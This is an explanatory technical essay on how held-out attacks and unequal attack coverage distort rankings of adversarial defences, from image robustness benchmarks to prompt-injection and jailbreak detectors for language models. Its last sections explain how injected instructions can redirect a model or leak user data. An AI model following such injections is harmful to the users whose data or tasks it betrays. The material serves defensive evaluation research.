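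The two repeated attacks are useful as a control, since new voices alone may make a detector do worse in the evaluation, even if it copes well with new attacks. According to the challenge overview, *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), the training data come from 20 speakers, the development data from 10 and the evaluation data from 48, with no speaker in more than one set. The recording conditions are identical across the sets.

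In an invented example, a detector has an error of 2% on the development data, 3% on the two known attacks in the evaluation and 12% on the eleven unknown ones. The new speakers seem to add about one percentage point and the new attacks up to nine, though some or all of those nine may arise because the unknown attacks are simply harder to detect. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), the paper that describes the database, reports that human listeners can't tell some of the fakes from genuine speech. To separate difficulty from novelty, an evaluator would need specialist detectors trained on each unknown attack, as with CR.

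The gap also depends on which attacks the organisers hold back. *An explainability study of the constant Q cepstral coefficient spoofing countermeasure* (2020) found that two standard detectors performed very differently on six of the attacks in the evaluation set. A different selection of unknown attacks might therefore reverse the detectors' ranking.

The "unknown" attacks also differ widely in how new they are. Eight of the eleven unknown systems are of the same broad kinds as the training systems, and the other three are hybrids that combine methods that were separate in training. In another part of the challenge, on replayed recordings, the organisers simulated a room, a loudspeaker and a microphone. They used the same procedure for the training and evaluation attacks, but with different random acoustic and replay settings. A good result on these attacks shows that a detector tolerates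 new settings, but is little evidence that it can detect a new method of attack.

If a test has only a few types of attack, an evaluator can hold out each one in turn. In face spoofing, for example, an impostor may show the camera a printed photograph, play a video or wear a mask. The evaluator trains a detector on photographs and videos and tests it on masks, then repeats this with photographs held out and again with videos held out. Each type is held out once, so the result doesn't depend on which one the evaluator chose.

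Li and Ji tested Defense-VAE this way, and their results show why the separate results matter. The average loss over their three held-out attacks is about 16 points, which greatly understates the danger from CW and overstates it for the other two.

A test that leaves out each training attack in turn evaluates a training method rather than a finished model, because the evaluator needs a new model for each attack left out. Benchmarks that accept only finished models, such as RobustBench, therefore can't use it.

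### What organisers can check

RobustBench's rules are the easiest to enforce because the organisers can test almost every requirement on the submitted model. They run AutoAttack themselves, and the software warns them if a model breaks one of the technical restrictions. They can measure a model's accuracy within the bound without knowing how its designers trained it.

ImageNet-UA and the "% Attacks Seen" column both require a model's training history, but the finished model contains no record of it. If a model resists elastic attacks far better than StAdv, its designers may have trained it on elastic attacks, but there could be an innocent explanation, such as unusual pretraining data. Organisers could also ask for the training code and rerun it, but this would be expensive and would not reveal whether results on the test attacks had influenced the designers' choice of model. In practice,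 both benchmarks depend on designers being honest and remembering every attack that influenced their choices.

A challenge with a deadline has a better safeguard, because entrants can't train on evaluation recordings they don't yet have. But they may have access to the methods used to make those recordings. The ASVspoof organisers built some of their 17 systems with popular open-source toolkits, so a team could make its own fakes with the same toolkits and train on them, perhaps without knowing that it had reproduced an unknown attack. The safeguard is therefore complete only if entrants use no outside data, and the organisers would have to trust them on that as well.

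### After the attacks become public

Designers of defences on RobustBench are supposed to know the attack, AutoAttack, so publishing it does no harm in itself. However, they may fit their models to AutoAttack's particular search methods instead of to every perturbation within the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 bound. Croce and colleagues therefore welcome adaptive attacks from outsiders. They see a similar danger for attack designers, many of whom test on the same few models. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the two strongest attacks differed by only 0.03 points of accuracy, so a small gain there is little evidence of how an attack would do against other defences.

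The attacks in ImageNet-UA were public from the start, in code that makes them fast and easy to run, so they are equally convenient for testing and training. To calibrate UAR, Kang and colleagues even had to train specialist models on every test attack, which meant working out how to do the kind of training they ask entrants to avoid.

MultiRobustBench allows designers to train on its attacks, and the percentage beside their entry rises when they do. Someone could train on all nine types at full strength, report 100%, and be ranked with a model that has seen only unaltered images. If many designers did this, the leaderboard would gradually become a full-knowledge test, and older defences would fall in the ranking without having become weaker. Dai and colleagues plan to add new attacks as researchers invent them. This would lower the percentages again, but they would have to retest every model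 on each new attack at all twenty strengths.

The ASVspoof organisers deliberately made their database public, and by November 2019 anyone could download it with its labels for academic or commercial use. Researchers can now repeat experiments and study individual attacks, but the test attacks are unknown to a detector designed since then only if its designers chose not to look at them. To restore the original conditions, the organisers need new attacks and a new deadline. Even then, a competition can identify the best defences only at the time it takes place, as Croce and colleagues say of two competitions on adversarial images held in 2017 and 2018.

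### Which honest designers lose out

Broad defences do badly on a leaderboard for a single threat model. Tramèr and Boneh's MAX model, for example, lost a little ℓ∞ accuracy but gained a lot on ℓ1, and an ℓ∞ leaderboard would show only the loss. RobustBench's technical restrictions also exclude some defences that may work. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and that their restrictions may bias the leaderboard, and they promise to relax the restrictions once reliable standard tests exist.

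A rule against training on the test attacks is hardest on designers who have a practical reason to train on one of them. A company whose image filter must handle heavily compressed pictures has good reason to train on JPEG attacks, but it would then have no valid ImageNet-UA score. It could leave JPEG out of the average and report the other seven accuracies, but its result would no longer be comparable with those of other defences. Designers who follow the rule are also at a disadvantage against any who break it without saying so.

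MultiRobustBench ranks specialised defences on attacks they never claimed to withstand, so a model trained on ℓ2 attacks loses points for failing against warps even if it does everything its designers promised. Disclosure also puts a team at a slight disadvantage. If a team reports that it used StAdv results to choose between models, a careful reader will count StAdv as seen and discount the score. If another team did the same but didn't report it, a lower percentage of the test attacks will be counted as seen, and its defence will look better at generalising.

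A fixed training set holds back teams whose main contribution is better data. If a spoofing challenge forbids outside recordings, a team that has collected thousands of hours of real fraud attempts can't use them, although a bank choosing a detector would want the team to use them. Holding out each attack type in turn holds back teams whose methods are slow to train, because they have to train a separate model for each type. With nine types, a method that takes a week to train needs nine weeks of computing for one result, and a team with a faster method can try many more ideas in that time.

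## How unequal attack coverage changes rankings

People who read a leaderboard tend to treat the top entry as the most robust method. If defence A scores higher than defence B on a test of many attacks, that conclusion follows only under five assumptions:

1. The measured accuracies are close to the true ones.
2. The tested attacks are a fair sample of the attacks that matter.
3. A and B were equally prepared for the tested attacks.
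4. Other reasonable ways of combining the accuracies would also put A ahead.
5. A's lead comes from its method, not from its network, training data or length of training.

Weak attacks can make the accuracies wrong, and adaptive attacks fix this. But the other four assumptions can fail even when every accuracy on the leaderboard is correct.

### A lead that depends on the mix of attacks

In the following invented example, defence A was trained on attacks 1 and 2, while defence B was trained on none of the attacks in the test.

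| Attack | Seen in training by | A (%) | B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90 | 55 |
| 2 | A | 90 | 55 |
| 3 | neither | 30 | 55 |
| 4 | neither | 30 | 55 |
| 5 (added later) | neither | 30 | 55 |

On the first four attacks, A averages 60 and B averages 55. When the evaluator adds attack 5, A's average falls to 54 and B's stays at 55, so B now leads even though neither model has changed.

If a fraction s of the test consists of attacks that A has seen, A's average is 90s + 30(1 − s). This exceeds 55 only if s is above 25/60, or about 42%. The first version of the test is above that threshold, at 50%, and the second is below it, at 40%. More generally, if A does better on the attacks it has seen and B does better on the rest, A leads only if

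$$s>\frac{\text{B's lead on the rest}}{\text{A's lead on the attacks it has seen}+\text{B's lead on the rest}}$$

The same happens with real defences. Of the two CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues compared, the ℓ∞-trained one was 31 points better under ℓ∞ attacks and 44 points worse under ℓ1 attacks. It would therefore have the higher average score only if ℓ∞ attacks made up more than 59% of the test.

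### Whether the tested attacks represent others

The mix of attacks would matter less if the defence that did best on some attacks usually did best on others. Evidence from ordinary changes in the data is encouraging. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models and compared their accuracy on images from the same source as the training data and on images from elsewhere. After rescaling both accuracies, they found that a straight line predicted the accuracy of 1,060 CIFAR-10 models on a rebuilt test set almost perfectly from their accuracy on the original one (R² = 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit). A model that ranked higher on one set nearly always ranked higher on the other.

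The relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data was weaker than usual for some artificial distortions, including Gaussian noise, and weaker still for slides of breast-cancer tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. None of these changes came from an attacker, who would look for cases where high accuracy on familiar data is misleading.

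Robustness to artificial changes is also a poor guide to robustness in general. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues (2020) calculated how much better models did on naturally different images than their ordinary accuracy would predict. They compared this with the accuracy the models lost under corruptions and adversarial attacks. In one set of eight comparisons, the correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.61. They conclude that improved robustness to corruptions or attacks does not in general bring robustness to natural changes.

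Even a slightly stronger version of the same change can reorder the methods. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained MNIST classifiers on clean and very slightly noisy digits, then tested them at ten levels of random noise. The table shows four of their training methods, including ordinary training (ERM) and three methods meant to generalise better to unfamiliar data (VREx, Mixup and CAD). Each figure averages the three models, out of twenty, that did best at noise level 4.

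| Method | Small network, level 4 (%) | Small network, level 5 (%) | Small network, level 6 (%) | ResNet-50, level 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 97.4 |
| VREx | 90.1 | 74.3 | 53.4 | 64.6 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 | 85.4 |
| CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 | 78.8 |

With the small network, CAD and Mixup are practically tied at level 4, but Mixup is five points ahead at level 5 and almost eleven at level 6, so an evaluator who stopped at level 4 would have missed Mixup's advantage.

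The last column shows that a method's lead can depend on the network. Ordinary training (ERM) is the worst of the four methods with the small network and the best with ResNet-50, so VREx is more robust than ERM only with the small network. The noise here is random, not adversarial, but nothing suggests that rankings of adversarial defences depend less on the network.

### The top of the MultiRobustBench leaderboard

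In MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues rank 16 models by average CR and, separately, by worst-case CR. The models differ in network, data and training attacks. On average CR, models that use Madaan, Shin and Hwang's SAT with learned noise came first and third. Models from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* by Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) came second and seventh. WRN-28-10 is a wide network, much larger than the ResNet-18 used for the specialists.

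| Rank on average CR | Defence | Attacks used in training | Test attacks seen (%) | Network | Additional images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SAT with learned noise | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 8.84 | WRN-28-10 | real |
| 2 | Rebuffi and colleagues | ℓ2 | 2.76 | WRN-28-10 | a million synthetic |
| 3 | SAT with learned noise | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 8.84 | WRN-28-10 | none |
| 4 or 5 | Variation regularisation | LPIPS | 11.60 | ResNet-50 | none |
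| 4 or 5 | Manifold regularisation | none (random changes) | 0.55 | ResNet-18 | none |
| 6 | Perceptual adversarial training | LPIPS | 11.60 | ResNet-50 | none |
| 7 | Rebuffi and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 3.87 | WRN-28-10 | synthetic |

The top three models have average CRs of 67.76, 65.44 and 63.54. The first and third use the same training method, network and training attacks, so the 4.2-point gap between them is probably due to the first model's extra images. That gap is larger than the first model's 2.3-point lead over the second. The second model also had a million extra images, although the leaderboard marks it as having no extra data, apparently because the images are synthetic. The ranking therefore doesn't show that the top method is the best, because we don't know how the top two methods would do with each other's data.

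The two entries by Rebuffi and colleagues show how much the choice of training attack matters. They use the same method and network and differ in whether they were trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, but one comes second on the multi-attack leaderboard and the other seventh. Dai and colleagues mention that this method led RobustBench at the time.

The percentage of attacks each model was trained on does not explain the ranking. Manifold regularisation was trained on only one of the 181 test cases, the unaltered image, yet it ranked above perceptual adversarial training, which was trained on 21 times as many and used a larger network. The second-placed model was trained on less than a third as many test cases as the third-placed model.

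Coverage could still affect the ranking, because the percentage leaves out much of the benefit of training on a family of attacks. The first-place model had trained on 11 attacks that the second-place model had not, five ℓ1 and six ℓ∞. If those 11 alone produced its lead, its accuracy relative to the specialists would have to be 38 points higher than the second-place model's on each of them, which is unlikely for such weak attacks. But training on weak ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks also helps against stronger ones, and an advantage of 10.5 points on each of the 40 attacks in those two families would produce the whole lead. The published averages don't show whether this happened.

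The best models against warps are outside the top three. The seventh-place model, which trained on ℓ∞ attacks, has the highest average CR on elastic attacks, at 38.48. Perceptual adversarial training, in sixth place, has the highest on StAdv, at 50.35. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to choosing a defence for a system whose attackers are likely to warp images.

### The worst-case leaderboard

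The top three models on worst-case CR are variation regularisation with LPIPS training (3.30), perceptual adversarial training (3.04) and manifold regularisation (2.47). They rank fourth to sixth on average CR, so the two measures share no models in their top three.

When Dai and colleagues also ranked the defences by maximum CR, the same three models led, but in reverse order. The divisor in maximum CR is the same for every defence, so this score ranks them by their lowest accuracy. Manifold regularisation therefore has the highest minimum accuracy of the three, and it comes third in the main ranking only because that ranking accounts for the difficulty of each attack.

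These differences are also small compared with chance variation. With accuracy near 3%, using a different random sample of 10,000 images would typically change the result by about 0.2 points. The 0.26 gap between the first two CRs is therefore hardly evidence that one defence is more robust than the other.

By contrast, the average-case top three keep their order under expected CR. Their ranking is less sensitive to the formula, though it still depends on the choice of attacks, networks and data. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a single-author preprint, cites Dai and colleagues' MultiRobustBench paper as evidence that new attacks invert leaderboard rankings. MultiRobustBench does not support such a general claim, because it ranks all the models on one fixed set of attacks and never compares their order before and after adding an attack.

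### Conclusions that changed with unseen attacks in the test

Dai and colleagues trained their own models, changing one factor at a time, to separate the effects of network size, training length and extra data. They trained against four kinds of attack (ℓ2, ℓ∞, LPIPS, and all three ℓp families together) and tested against the leaderboard's nine families.

Earlier work had found that larger networks are more robust when trained and tested on the same ℓp attack. On the wider test, smaller ResNets usually did better with all four kinds of training attack. With ℓ∞ training, ResNet-101 classified far more unaltered images correctly than the smaller networks but had a lower CR. Among the LPIPS-trained models, however, larger networks tended to have higher worst-case CRs on StAdv and ReColor, while smaller ones did better on the other seven attack families. A test made up only of warps and colour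 changes might therefore have favoured larger networks.

Extra data always raised average CR, but its effect on worst-case CR depended on the training attack:

| Attacks used in training | Average CR with extra data | Worst-case CR with extra data | Stability constant with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | higher | about the same | about the same |
| ℓ∞ | higher | about the same | better |
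| ℓ2 | higher | lower | better |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | higher | higher | about the same |

For LPIPS training, adding the million synthetic images left the overall worst case "about the same", although it raised worst-case CR on LPIPS, all three ℓp families and both JPEG attacks, and lowered it considerably on StAdv and ReColor. It brought no improvement on elastic attacks, which almost always have the lowest ratio, so the changes on the other eight families barely affect the overall worst case. Without elastic attacks in the benchmark, the organisers might have reported that extra data helps or harms in the worst case, depending on which family was then the weakest.

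The effect of training length also depends on one family, because elastic attacks caused the fall in worst-case CR during long LPIPS training. Against LPIPS attacks, worst-case CR peaked after about 100 passes and then declined, which suggests that the models had begun to overfit to the training images. Against most other families, it was highest at the end of training. Designers often stop training when accuracy under the training attack peaks, but here that would have been too early for most unseen families and too late for elastic attacks.

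These experiments show that advice based on tests with the training attack can be wrong for other attacks, and that a single attack family can determine a benchmark's worst-case result. They cover only one small image set and one type of network, with three runs for each setting, so they don't establish that small networks or long training are better in general.

### Coverage as a merit of the defence

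One can object that the ranking needs no correction, since A does withstand attacks 1 and 2, even if this is because its designers prepared it for them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt make the same point about language models in a paper discussed below: "What's an unfair advantage for some may be the feature of others." An organisation buying a finished image filter has no reason to care whether the filter's robustness came from a clever training method or from a long list of training attacks.

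Broad coverage is also hard to achieve, because training on more attack families usually takes more computation and, in Tramèr and Boneh's tests, reduced accuracy somewhat on each. A method that let designers train on nine families without losing much accuracy on any of them would be a real advance, even if it didn't help against a tenth family.

The objection is strongest when the attacks in use are mostly familiar. If 80% of the attacks on a system are of kinds 1 and 2, A's expected accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78%, compared with B's 55%. But this calculation assumes that attackers don't change their methods. Attackers who notice that attack 3 works better against A will switch to it, and A's accuracy will then fall to 30%, while B's stays at 55%. Coverage therefore protects best against attackers who reuse published attacks without checking which ones succeed.

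A's 60 to 55 lead is a good reason to choose A over B as a finished product for that list of attacks, but it is weak evidence that A's method is better. If B's designers added attacks 1 and 2 to their own training, A's lead might disappear. To claim that A's method is better, A's designers have to show that it would still lead if both teams had trained on the same attacks.

### Scoring only what the defences have not seen

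The simplest correction is to report separate scores for seen and unseen attacks, as MultiRobustBench does in its "CR-in" and "CR-out" charts. A would score 90 on seen attacks and 30 on unseen ones.

Comparing two models by their unseen scores is harder because each model has a different set of unseen attacks. Under the benchmark's counting rule, a model trained on three ℓp families has 165 unseen attacks, including 45 stronger versions of attacks it trained on. An LPIPS-trained model has 160, all from other families. The first model's unseen score therefore partly measures performance on families it trained on, which probably makes the model look better at generalising than it is.

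An evaluator can avoid this by comparing all models on the same attacks, taken only from families that no entrant trained on. On the published leaderboard, the families that no model has declared training on are elastic, ℓ1 JPEG, ℓ∞ JPEG, ReColor and StAdv, which account for 100 of the 180 attacks. In the invented example, the comparison would use attacks 3, 4 and 5, and B would win by 55 to 30.

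This is the best correction available for models that already exist, since it needs no new training. It has three weaknesses:

- The five families are not equally strange to all the models. LPIPS training overlaps with all of them, and ℓ∞ training helps a great deal against JPEG attacks, which make up 40 of the 100.
- The set shrinks as entrants join. If one new team trains on StAdv, the evaluator has to drop StAdv for everyone, and a team that trains on all nine families leaves nothing to compare.
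- It ignores how well the models do on the attacks they know, which any buyer would want to know too.

The evaluator could use more of the attacks by comparing models in pairs, testing each pair on every attack that neither model has seen. But these comparisons may not produce a ranking. Suppose model X trained on attack 1, Y on attack 2 and Z on attack 3. X beats Y on attack 3, Y beats Z on attack 1, and Z beats X on attack 2. Each comparison is fair, but no ranking of the three models is consistent with all the results.

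A different approach is to ask whether a model does better on unseen data than its score on familiar data would predict. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) sets out the calculation that Taori and colleagues introduced for natural changes in images:

$$\tilde\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ood}}(f)-\tilde\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{id}}(f)\big)$$

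Here acc_id is model f's accuracy on data like its training data, and acc_ood is its accuracy on different data. The function β̃, obtained by fitting a line to many baseline models, predicts acc_ood from acc_id. A positive result means that the model generalises better than models with similar acc_id.

For attacks, the familiar score could be accuracy on the training attacks and the other score accuracy on the unseen ones. The same paper fits separate baseline lines for models trained on two image collections, ImageNet and YFCC-15M, and ℓ2-trained and LPIPS-trained defences would probably also need separate lines. However, the leaderboard has too few models to fit a reliable line for any group: four trained on ℓ2 attacks, four on ℓ∞ attacks, five on three ℓp families, two on LPIPS attacks and one on no attacks.

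### Holding out families and resampling attacks

An evaluator can compare defence methods rather than finished models by holding out each attack family in turn, as in the face-spoofing example, and retraining every method on the remaining families with the same network, images and amount of computation. This removes the differences in attack coverage, as well as the differences in network and data that obscure the MultiRobustBench ranking.

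The evaluator should leave related attack families out of training together. Training on ℓ1 JPEG attacks also prepares a model for ℓ∞ JPEG attacks, and elastic attacks are adapted from StAdv. Eight of the nine families then form four groups: ℓp changes, JPEG, warps and colour changes. The ninth, LPIPS attacks, overlaps with all four groups and is best excluded altogether. With three runs per group, each method needs 12 training runs. If each run took the 61 hours that Dai and colleagues needed for MAX training on four attacks, one method would take a month on the same hardware.

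A fixed recipe may favour some methods over others, since Li and colleagues found that a method can be the best with one network and the worst with another. Evaluators can reduce this bias by repeating the test with a second network and giving every team the same budget for tuning on the training families. The design also doesn't fit some methods well. For example, manifold regularisation uses no attacks, so leaving out a family doesn't change its training, although its results on each family can still be compared with those of other methods.

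Resampling takes much less computation because it only reuses accuracies the evaluator already has. The evaluator draws attacks at random from the test, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculates the ranking. After repeating this thousands of times, the evaluator can report a range of ranks for each defence instead of a single rank.

In the invented example with four attacks, A comes first in 69% of the resampled sets. With attack 5 included, it comes first in only 32%. In both cases the ranking depends on the mix of attacks, but readers could not tell this from the published scores, which would be 60 to 55 with four attacks or 54 to 55 with five.

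*Benchmark Transparency* (2024) uses a similar procedure for ordinary test data. It ranks models on 200 random subsamples to estimate how much rankings vary by chance, then checks whether subsamples chosen for a particular property change the ranking by more than that. The choice of data affected rankings less than it affected scores, but samples selected for difficulty or noise still produced clearly different rankings.

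The evaluator should draw whole families of attacks. Dai and colleagues search for the smallest strength at which an attack fools the model on each image, and use it to derive the accuracies at all twenty strengths. These accuracies are closely related, so drawing them separately would make the ranking look more certain than it is. When the evaluator draws nine families with replacement, any particular family is missing from about 35% of the sets. A worst-case conclusion that depends on elastic attacks would therefore fail in the sets without them.

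Resampling can't add attacks that aren't in the test. If A did better than the other defences against all nine families, it would come first in every resampled set, even if it failed against a tenth family. Resampling also doesn't correct for unequal coverage unless the evaluator first removes the attacks that some of the defences were trained on.

### Preparing every model for the test

The evaluator can let every model train on the test attacks instead of removing those that some models have already trained on. This correction comes from work on language models, whose developers often add material similar to benchmark questions to the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and distinguish it from training on the test questions themselves. They consider it acceptable,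 or at least unavoidable, and doubt that anyone can detect or forbid it effectively.

One study compared 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The study then gave every model the same additional training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematical problems. Older models gained far more from this training than newer ones, and the gaps shrank to half a point on both tests and were no longer statistically significant.

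To check the explanation, the researchers deliberately produced the same kind of gap. They trained copies of the older models on the test task, which put the copies 9 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Giving the originals and the copies the same further training reduced both gaps to 0.6 points. This adjustment also changed comparisons between developers' models. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families performed similarly for the amount of computation used to train them.

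Equal preparation also makes rankings from different tests more similar. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training each model on each benchmark's practice data. Training raised the average Kendall's τ between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so, ignoring ties, agreement rose from 76% of pairs to about 88%. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect for two mathematical tests, using one worked example and the test questions instead of a separate training set.

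*Leaderboard Incentives* also gives a theoretical argument for having organisers tune every model before testing. It treats a leaderboard as a game between developers, each of whom decides how to prepare a model. It proves that current benchmarks produce games without a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing strategy alone. If the organisers do the tuning, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the models rank by their underlying quality.

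An organiser could apply the same idea to adversarial defences by briefly training every entrant on all nine attack families before ranking them. This would remove A's advantage from having trained on attacks 1 and 2, but B's designers could no longer demonstrate what they intended, because no attack in the test would be unseen. The ranking would show which model adapts best once the attacks are known. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit and recommend testing models as released when the question is how ready they are for use.

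The organiser can keep part of the test unseen by giving every model the same training on some groups of families, such as ℓp and JPEG attacks, and scoring it on others, such as warps and colour changes. Entrants who have already trained on warps would still have an advantage, so the scored groups must be ones that no entrant has trained on. The organiser should also record each model's accuracy on those groups before the extra training, because that training can destroy the robustness the test is meant to measure. Updating on StAdv alone destroyed ℓ∞ robustness in Dai and colleagues' work on continual training.

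## Held-out attacks in tests of language-model defences

Researchers who test defences for language models also have to compare defences prepared for different attacks. They have less information for this comparison, because attacks on text are harder to define than attacks on images, and developers rarely publish all their training data.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. People write some jailbreaks by hand, and programs generate others. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model processes for a user, such as an email or a web page. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker can change its task or make it leak the user's data.

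A detector scores how likely each prompt is to be an attack, and the system blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold. Some detectors are probes, small classifiers that read the protected model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Others are guard models, separate language models trained to recognise attacks from the text alone. Another defence is further training, which changes the protected model or adds a small trained component to it so that the model itself refuses more attacks.

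### What K and K_learner mean for text

Attacks on text have no ε because there is no agreed way to measure how far a disguised request is from the original. The set of test attacks, K, is therefore a list of names, each of which may refer to a search algorithm, a collection of human-written prompts, or the place where an injected instruction appears.

The number of named attacks in a test can overstate how varied the attacks are. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on twelve jailbreak families, but three of them use the same method of persuasive rewriting and differ only in which language model does the rewriting. In another family, the published prompts all made the same request with different additions, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a version with 850 distinct requests.

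K_learner, the set of attacks a defence has information about, is even harder to establish. Developers train language models on web text that may include published jailbreaks, and then train them to refuse harmful requests. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five released models before adding its own defence, and they already rejected between 43% and 87% of the test attacks. Outsiders can't tell which attacks produced that robustness. A "held-out" attack is therefore usually held out only from the added defence's training, and readers need results for the model without that defence for comparison.

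In *HarmBench*, an early benchmark, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested 33 models and defences against 18 attacks. They had trained one of the models themselves against GCG, an automated search for text to add to a request. This model had an advantage on part of the test because the attacks included GCG and close variants of it. It was compared directly with models that had no such training, and it had the third-lowest average attack success. Mazeika and colleagues reported smaller gains against attacks unlike GCG, and they published results for each attack, so readers can leave GCG out. Later studies state the overlap between training and test attacks more openly but have no common rule for scoring it. Obidov and colleagues, for example, mark six of their nine test attacks as unseen, but their main score averages all nine.

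### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

If attack families are hard to define, an evaluator can hold out whole datasets instead. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract a secret password, and harmless prompts. Fomin merged two datasets built on the same password game, which left 17 for the test.

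The detector is a probe that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations at the end of the user's message and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. Fomin tested it in two ways:

- In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the evaluator shuffles all the prompts together and splits them into five parts. A probe trains on four parts and scores the fifth, and each part takes one turn as the test.
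- In leave-one-dataset-out testing, a probe trains on 16 datasets and scores the seventeenth, and each dataset takes one turn as the test.

The main measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Fomin pooled the scores from all test rounds before calculating the AUC.

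| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs printed for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9 points, so one of the three numbers must be slightly off.) For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe puts an attack and a harmless prompt in the wrong order in about 4 of 1,000 pairs under cross-validation and about 88 of 1,000 on a new dataset.

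Six datasets have official test splits, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on each test split with and without the rest of that dataset in the training data. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Malicious (%) | Accuracy, same dataset in training (%) | Accuracy, dataset held out (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
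| Qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small gaps like the last two may be partly chance.

A probe can do well in cross-validation by learning which dataset a prompt came from. Of the 17 datasets, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so recognising any of those eleven is enough to classify its prompts correctly. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, a task where guessing among 18 would be right 5.6% of the time. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations, and 96.6% of the time using activations re-expressed as a larger set of more interpretable features.

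This shows that a shortcut exists, but not that it causes the whole gap. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered average held-out accuracy by 1.75 points. Accuracy on one set of email injections rose by 21.4 points, while accuracy on injections in tool outputs fell by 34.4. Information about a prompt's source apparently overlaps with information about whether it is an attack, so a designer can't remove the first without losing some of the second. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried improved average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

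Pooling may also exaggerate the AUC gap. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the pooled scores come from 17 probes with different training data, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. This affects cross-validation less because its five probes train on nearly the same mixture. Pooling can't explain the whole gap, because a single probe scores all the prompts in each dataset that contains both attacks and harmless prompts, and the held-out AUC on those datasets still ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655.

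The held-out scores for the models other than Llama-3.1-8B are probably somewhat too high, because Fomin chose which layer of activations to read by looking at accuracy on the held-out datasets. That puts those datasets in the knowledge set, although no probe was trained on the dataset it was tested on. The choice can make a large difference, since average held-out accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the layers and positions tested.

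### Why a held-out dataset is not a held-out attack

The Enron dataset is a collection of ordinary emails and contains no attacks. When Fomin held it out of training, accuracy on it fell by 16.6 points because the probe flagged more of the unfamiliar emails as malicious. These false positives are a serious fault in a detector, but they don't show whether it can detect new attacks.

A held-out dataset can also contain the same kinds of attack as the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests, so when Fomin held out AdvBench, the probe still trained on similar requests from HarmBench. To remove this overlap, Fomin also held out whole categories of data. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset held out to 44.6% with both held out. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in other material, holding out the whole category lowered accuracy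 by only about one more point, so training on other datasets in the same category had hardly helped.

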